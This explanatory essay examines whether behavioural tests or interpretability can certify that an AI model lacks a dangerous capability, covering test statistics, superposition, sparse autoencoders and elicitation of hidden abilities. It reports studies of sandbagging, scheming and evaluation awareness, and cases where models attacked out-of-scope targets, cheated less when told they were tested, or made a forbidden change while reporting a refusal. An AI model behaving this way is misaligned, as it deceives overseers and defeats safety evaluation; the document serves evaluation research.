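# Can interpretability certify that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

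## What it means to say a model lacks a capability

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on text and then on examples of useful work. They don't program its abilities by hand, and they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it. A few abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, are dangerous enough that companies and governments want to know before release whether the model has them. A claim of absence is a claim that a model can't do a stated task at a stated success rate, given a stated amount of effort to bring the capability out. Most evidence for such claims comes from the model's outputs. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, might supply a different kind of evidence.

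Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, regularly claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a dangerous weapon and deploy it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. With AI models no better than those of 2023, this work would require a specialist who is among the few hundred best in the world. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of that specialist. Both thresholds concern what people can do with the model, so the capability depends partly on the user.

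In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, so "below CB-2" means little unless the policy version is specified.

These judgments also matter to regulators. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which a developer writes the argument that a system is safe enough, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. The decision-makers did not run the tests and have to rely on the wording of the claim.

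### Capability, willingness and long tasks

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Two commercial products illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. If Fable blocks a question, the user learns something about the safeguards but not whether the underlying model could have answered.

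Propensities also affect ordinary test scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in traits such as risk aversion lead to predictable differences in task performance. In the worst case, a model sandbags, performing below its true ability on the evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy that sets such effects aside. Under this definition, a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is unclear what trying amounts to for a language model, but the definition is right to count a failed attempt against a capability only if the model really tried.

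Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, keep the two apart with a product of probabilities. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

An inability argument is meant to show that the first or last factor is small. Evidence of good character is relevant to the middle factor, but Balesni and colleagues consider the science in that area too immature to be the core of a developer's safety argument. A model that behaves well in every test may have a tiny middle factor while the first and last are large.

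A model may know enough to answer every textbook question about a long procedure and still produce a plan that fails. If a plan has 40 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 13 percent of the time. At 0.99 per step, it works about 67 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore turn a model that knows about a task into one that can do it.

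Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 found a gap of this type. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, and 13 of 16 participants in the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and the relative importance of technical details.

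### Why effort belongs in the claim

A test score belongs to a model together with a way of using it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a definition that makes the dependence explicit. Take a distribution Q of questions and a distribution P of prompts, and let m(M; q, p) measure how well model M does on question q under prompt p. The capability is present if

E[ m(M; q, p) ] ≥ τ, averaging over q from Q and p from P,

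where τ is a baseline. Performance must beat the baseline by a significant margin and keep doing so under small changes of wording. With different prompts, the same weights can pass or fail.

Tools matter in the same way. The teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model. A low score in such a test may partly reflect the software around the weights.

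Whether a model lacks a capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds with probability r on each independent try, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k, which is about 0.63 for r = 0.01 and k = 100. A 1 percent success rate can therefore be very useful to someone who can recognise a good answer, but the hundred tries help much less if the user can't tell a sound plan from a plausible bad one, because they still have to choose between them.

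With enough examples and computing power, developers could fine-tune almost any large model, meaning train it further on examples of a task, to do almost anything that similar models already do. Balesni and colleagues point out that an outsider might fine-tune a model to execute harmful plans that it previously could neither devise nor carry out. Since developers cannot realistically show that a model could never learn a task, a usable claim has to limit the amount of further training it covers. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and another for additional training, expressed as a share of the original training compute. Once actual improvements or training exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

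### Four claims of rising strength

Planning a laboratory procedure is a convenient example because it is harmless in itself but close to the worrying cases. The model receives an aim, a list of equipment and a deadline, and must write a plan that a competent technician could follow to get the intended result. Developers already test similar tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview included a virology protocol "uplift" trial, which measures how much a model improves people's work.

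The weakest claim is that nobody observed the capability in testing. Suppose evaluators gave the model sixty planning problems and graders rejected every plan. The claim covers only those results, so it would remain true even if the prompts were clumsy, the problems were unusually hard, or the model went on to solve the next problem.

A stronger claim is that the model's success rate is below some number p on a stated set of tasks, with the model run in a stated way. For example, the claim that fewer than 2 percent of a model's plans for procedures in a catalogue would work covers plans that nobody has requested yet, so evaluators need statistics to infer it from a finite sample. An average can also hide a dependable capability in a narrow field. A model could average 2 percent by getting any procedure right one time in fifty, or by always succeeding on one procedure in fifty and never on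 the rest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying each task separately. Given a fixed computing budget, a task is effectively impossible if the model's probability of success is below a tiny bound ε, and reliably solvable if the probability reaches a higher bound δ. Tasks in between show high variance.

Stronger again is the claim that nobody could bring the capability out within a stated budget. Write r(e) for the success rate under elicitation method e, where elicitation covers prompting, tools, fine-tuning and edits to the model's internals. The claim is then

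r(e) < p for every method e that costs no more than B.

For the laboratory example, B might be six weeks of expert time and $100,000 of computing. The claim is hard to establish because evaluators try only a handful of methods, but it covers every method within that budget, including those they did not think of and those someone will invent next year. Balesni and colleagues ask for elicitation that comes close to the model's maximum capability, or a sound way to extrapolate to that maximum from observed performance. They describe the science of both as nascent.

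The strongest claim is that the capability is not present in the weights at all. This claim specifies no budget for eliciting the capability, and it is the hardest of the four to make precise. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal numbers while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is workable, but it doesn't settle how to classify a short fine-tuning run, which may teach the model to plan procedures or merely lead it to use a skill it already had. Planning a procedure also draws on chemistry, arithmetic, the ordering of steps and a sense of what tends to go wrong, rather than on a single component of the network. A generally useful model will have most of these abilities, so calling planning absent requires some account of how the network combines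 them.

The order of strength can fail when the budget allows training. A model may lack a skill today and still learn it from a weekend of fine-tuning, so absence from the weights does not then guarantee the budget claim. A company worried about thieves copying the weights should care most about the budget claim. Absence from the weights matters more to someone who wants to know what the model contains now. Behavioural tests alone cannot establish that absence, because a capability may be present without ever appearing in a test.

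### What researchers can read inside a network

A language model processes text through a series of layers. While it handles an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector h with m entries. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, for instance "this text is in French" or, in the laboratory case, "this step needs a sterile container". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model, in which feature i has a value fᵢ, usually zero, and a direction wᵢ, and the activations are the sum

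h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

That trained networks work roughly like this is a hypothesis, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, by means of directions that overlap. The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane. Place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

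w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of the arrows have an inner product of −½. We can read a feature back by projecting h onto its arrow and then applying ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU turns them into t, 0 and 0, so two dimensions are enough to recover all three values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout is ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and h = 0, the same as when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The scheme works because features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

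A researcher can look for a specific property with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read that property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, since many properties can be read even from networks with random weights. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can do badly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however small p is, while a ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or about 99 percent at p = 0.01.

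Probes find only what someone thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a list of directions without labels, by rebuilding the first network's activations from a few active entries at a time:

z = σ(Uh + b) (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c (decoder)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty)

Training sets the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ is typically ReLU, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how heavily the SAE is penalized for active entries in z. The columns of D make up the dictionary. Each column is called a latent, and zᵢ is the strength of latent i on a given input. The term "latent" is useful because a latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

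The three arrows show how a mismatch arises. Suppose each feature is either off or at strength 1. When features 1 and 2 occur together, h = w₁ + w₂, which is also an arrow of length one. An SAE with three latents along w₁, w₂ and w₃ needs two of them to rebuild this h, at a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth latent for the combination, it needs only one, at a penalty of λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a latent for "1 and 2 together", although the toy network has no such feature.

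For the same reason, the size of a dictionary, which researchers choose before training, is not a count of the network's features. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were ever active. The researchers who built Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, warn that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features. Enumerative safety is the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and finding none that is dangerous. It depends on how well the list matches the network.

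### What "certify" would demand

Certifying that a model lacks a capability means vouching for that claim in a form that other people can rely on and check, which takes more than a favourable result.

Certifying that a model lacks a capability requires a stated error rate, meaning how often the same procedure would pass a model that has the capability. This differs from p, which describes the model rather than the test. Nobody can estimate the error rate unless the evaluators decide in advance what result would count as failure. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have crossed it. The tolerable error rate depends on the stakes. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective that defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

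A claim that a model lacks a capability must also state which weights, tools, safeguards and users it covers, which version of the threshold it uses, and how much elicitation and further training it allows for. For the laboratory planner, a result about plans written in one attempt without web search would not carry over to a product that searches and revises for an hour.

The last requirement is an account of what nobody examined. Balesni and colleagues write that an inability argument assumes the developers thought of every capability that could lead to the harm, and that their tasks cover all of these capabilities or at least predict performance on the missing ones. They know of no agreed procedure for showing that the list of capabilities is complete. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation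 that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. For evidence from inside a network, the account would have to include the layers without a trained dictionary, the uninterpreted latents, and the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

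## What a clean behavioural test proves

Sixty laboratory plans, all rejected by the graders, could come from a model that can't plan. They could also come from a model that sometimes plans well and happened to fail sixty times. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

An evaluator who accepts a 5 percent risk of being fooled can rule out every p for which this chance is below 0.05. The boundary lies where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, taking logarithms,

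n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty clean trials support a success rate below about 5 percent. A rate below 1 percent requires 299 clean trials, and a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. If an expert needs half an hour to grade a plan, grading 299 plans takes about four working weeks and grading 300,000 takes about 75 working years.

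The 5 percent is the approximate chance that a model which succeeds exactly 1 percent of the time would pass the 299-trial test. Passing doesn't mean a model has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent, because that also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact version of the calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which runs from zero to an upper bound when no harmful output turns up. A clean result therefore doesn't single out zero, because every rate in that interval remains possible.

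If one of 299 trials produces a working plan, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. A test that allows one success needs 473 trials to support a rate below 1 percent.

### Why small success rates matter

If a model succeeds on 0.1 percent of tries, someone who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The table compares what a modest test would show with what a persistent user could get.

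| True success rate per try | Clean trials needed to rule it out (95%) | Chance of passing a 299-trial test | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.7% | 1% |

If evaluators try n times to elicit a dangerous capability and never succeed, the highest success rate they can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is one that would give a user with n tries a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators therefore have to make far more tries than the people they worry about. To show that a user with 1,000 tries has at most a 1 percent chance of success, they need about 300,000 tries without a success.

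The number of tries a test should allow for depends on the threat. An attacker may try thousands of software exploits, since a program can check each one in seconds, but could test far fewer laboratory plans, since each can take weeks to try out.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose the model is either at an elevated harm rate pᵤ or at an acceptable rate pₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

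Λ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]^n

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and smaller values favour the lower, acceptable rate. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests. The ratio is 0.77, meaning that a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who began with 50 percent belief in the higher rate would end at about 44 percent. With rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the same clean result would lower that belief to about 7 percent. The benchmark is therefore quite informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

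It is hard to distinguish a given rate of harmful output from half that rate, because the two hypotheses are close together. If a model with a 0.1 percent rate were instead compared with one that never produces the harmful output, the likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts would be 0.59, which is stronger evidence but still weak.

How large a shift to demand depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

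Past some point no realistic benchmark helps. If evaluators can afford N independent trials at most and want a clean result to cut the odds at least in half, the elevated rate has to exceed roughly

ln 2 / (N × (1 − r)),

where r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one. With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5 this is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful output in 72,000 prompts. Setting r to zero only halves the figure, so the result doesn't hang on the choice of comparison. It does hang on N, and 100,000 is generous for any task that needs expert grading. Kaur doesn't assert that help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the line, since the underlying rates are largely unmeasured. If a category does fall below it, Kaur's advice is to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

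A better test can be more informative than a larger one. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the model show the behaviour. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a model with an elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against one with an acceptable risk. A failed campaign has likelihood ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failure divides the odds of an elevated risk by nine. A benchmark at a harm rate of 0.1 percent would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the campaign succeeds just as often against elevated-risk models, but a failure divides the odds by only 1.5 because the campaign also succeeds against most acceptable ones. Kaur chose these values for illustration; they don't describe any real procedure.

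To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability. A small control experiment would still leave q₁ uncertain. If a campaign succeeds against the control in nine of ten replications, q₁ could be as low as 0.61 at 95 percent confidence. With q₁ that low and q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign would cut the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of about 2.3, rather than the factor of nine that q₁ = 0.9 would give.

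All of this concerns rates under a stated procedure. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark at about 1 for the stronger claim that no elicitation would bring the capability out, however many prompts the benchmark contains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, that nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluation has elicited the model's best performance.

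### Making the claim of absence carry the burden

A test for a dangerous capability should start by assuming that the capability is present. If it assumed absence, as drug trials usually assume that a drug has no effect, a small, sloppy test would leave that assumption in place. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), starts by assuming presence. It sets a safety threshold p₀ and tests whether k successes in n trials can establish that the true rate is below it. Until the data rule out a rate of p₀ or more, evaluators have no grounds to call the capability absent at that threshold.

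A model whose true success rate is below the threshold can also fail such a test. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent is well below a threshold of 1 percent, but it has a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing a test that allows no successes. Evaluators can lower that risk by running more trials and allowing a few successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which evaluators update a likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it is decisive either way. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. That helps with a test of a few hundred trials, but a test of 300,000 would still need at least 180,000 on average. Evaluators have to choose the stopping rule in advance, because if they run a fixed test and then keep adding trials until the result looks good,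 they no longer have a 5 percent error rate.

The two researchers applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to have adequate statistical power at the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them. The models may well have lacked the capabilities anyway.

### The novice biology trial

The same problem arises when evaluators measure what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use language models from Anthropic,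 Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous questions.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial can't show that the models had no effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in novices' success rate to an increase of about two and a half times.

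Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to reliably detect a difference between them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Given the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements in the trial suggest a modest benefit from using models. Participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an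 estimate of the worst case, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for results like this. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, which sets an upper and a lower limit. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is at or above the upper limit and one of the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower limit. They may conclude that the effect is negligibly small only if the data reject both hypotheses, though the test against the upper limit is the one that matters for safety.

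Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of an effect worth worrying about. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the interval for the core tasks is 2.62, which is decent evidence against a fivefold uplift but doesn't rule out a doubling. However, the limit must be set before the data are collected, and Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, so this reading applies the limit in hindsight.

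The choice of starting assumption also explains an apparent disagreement about testing many capabilities at once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for multiple tests, including Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error among them. With ten capabilities and an overall error of 5 percent, each test is allowed 0.5 percent, which raises the number of clean trials needed to support a rate below 1 percent from 299 to 528 per capability. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks. Both are right, because a stricter standard makes it harder to declare the model safe when a test starts by assuming the danger is present, but makes the danger harder to find in an ordinary uplift trial, which starts by assuming no effect.

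### Tasks and graders

A clean result puts an upper bound on the average success rate over the kinds of task in the test. It bounds the success rate on other tasks only under some assumption that links the tested tasks to the threat. The laboratory planner might fail on every procedure in a catalogue of teaching experiments but succeed on the procedure an attacker needs, and testing it on a million more teaching experiments would not reveal this.

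Evaluators can rarely test the threat itself, since that could mean running a real weapons project, so they use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for instance by explaining more than 25 percent of the variance in new data. That would improve on unsupported judgement, but a substitute that barely met the standard would leave about three quarters of the variance unexplained. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that beat experts on biology benchmarks did little to help novices with lab work, so the benchmarks probably exaggerated the danger. A substitute that is more awkward than the real task would understate the danger.

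Small changes in a test's wording can matter as much as the choice of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Evaluators who used only the second wording would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing no such attacks in 299 runs. These tests measured what the model tends to do, but the results of a capability test depend on wording in the same way.

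The result also depends on the grader. If graders recognise only half of the successes, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and if they consistently miss one type of success, the test provides no evidence about that type. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents on simulated office systems and judged damage by comparing the database before and after. One family of models made a forbidden change but reported that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

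### Trials that are not independent

Three hundred planning problems are not 300 independent trials if the evaluators wrote twelve and then produced 25 variations of each. A model that fails on one version will tend to fail on its siblings. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which the effective number of trials is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 trials are worth about 88, and the bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent. The correction is approximate, but it shows how quickly a long list of similar prompts loses value. Adding a thousand more variations of the same twelve problems would help very little.

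Published results often don't give readers enough information to make the adjustment. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which found harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts drew a harmful response. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Red-teaming can lead to a worse error. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one campaign, and counting it as a hundred trials inflates the sample size a hundredfold.

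Repeating the same task is still worthwhile because models can behave differently each time. Khurdi collected 2,128 runs from nine models and found no task on which a model caused damage every time. Among 13 model-task pairs that sometimes led to damage, a single run missed the problem 80 percent of the time on average. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise found failures under repeated sampling that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt can't reliably catch. Repetition gives a better estimate of how often a model fails on the task being repeated, but evaluators need to test a variety of tasks to learn about failures elsewhere.

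### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same during a test as it would elsewhere. Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in every commercial family the newest model scored highest. Models don't always mention that they recognise a test, so counting the mentions gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one.

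A little algebra shows what this could do to a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of the trials as tests and always fails those, while succeeding at rate r on the rest. Its observed success rate is (1 − a)r, and n clean trials limit r only to

r < 3 / [n(1 − a)].

With 299 clean trials and a = 0.9, the bound on r is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. If the model recognises every trial, there is no bound on r, however many trials are run. A positive control doesn't solve this problem if the control model performs openly and the model under test does not.

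A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do change it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a quick experiment that suggests otherwise, in which peralice added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

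In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) recounts that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 internally treated a situation as a test. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices went or how much they changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the test results are too reassuring, too alarming or about right.

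Most of this evidence concerns good behaviour, such as not cheating. In a capability test, the worry is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and a model could recognise every test without ever sandbagging. But evaluators already treat recognition as a reason to discount clean results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, that implies a rate below 0.015 percent. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. Apollo told OpenAI that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the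 model's alignment.

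## Telling a hidden capability from an absent one

A model can fail a test because it holds back, or because nobody found the right way to ask. Before treating failure as evidence of inability, evaluators therefore have to try other ways to bring the ability out. They can reword the prompt, add worked examples, or write the first words of the model's answer for it (prefilling). They can fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward correct ones. They can also edit its activations while it runs. If any of these methods raises the score, the original result may have understated what the model could do. If none does, the model may lack the ability, or the methods may be too weak to reveal it. Evaluators need positive controls to judge which is more likely.

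### Test models with a known answer

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that can serve as such controls. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, for example, but can't supply the ability itself by including a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden if the model possesses it but evaluators don't know a prompt that reveals it.

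A password-locked model has a hidden capability by construction. Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models by fine-tuning models of about seven billion weights to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The weaker model usually had about a billion weights. The researchers then tried to restore full performance without the password.

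Fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. A 2025 auditing game on sandbagging also had success with one demonstration. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a whole solution carries more information than a one-letter answer.

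Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many were used. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this affects real evaluations. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so its negative results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

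Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds without help. In one procedure, researchers ran 50 rounds, each time sampling 640 answers and training the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the 32,000 attempts in this procedure have only about a 27 percent chance of producing even one success to reward. This limitation is serious for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

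A lock added to these models by brief fine-tuning may be shallow and easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking the small models took two to four times as much data but still succeeded. The researchers also warn that a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways than a password-locked one does, and may be harder to bring out than an ability they had deliberately strengthened before locking it.

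### Steering failed in 2025 and worked in 2026

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation techniques on models with hidden abilities. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but that steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

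Le and colleagues reopened the question in August 2026 with a different edit. They record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the direction v, scaled to length one, from the sandbagging average to the honest one. They then change the activations h at a few selected layers:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h·v is the activations' current position along v, and t\* is their average position when the model is honest. Ordinary steering shifts the activations by a fixed amount from their current position, whereas reference-grafting replaces their position along v with t\*.

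The difference matters because the lock opens only past a threshold. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, the locked state sits at −28 along v and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers move the position upwards, accuracy stays low until roughly +31, about 61 percent of the way across, and then jumps. An evaluator who set the position to zero would remain well short of the threshold and would probably conclude that the direction had little to do with the missing ability.

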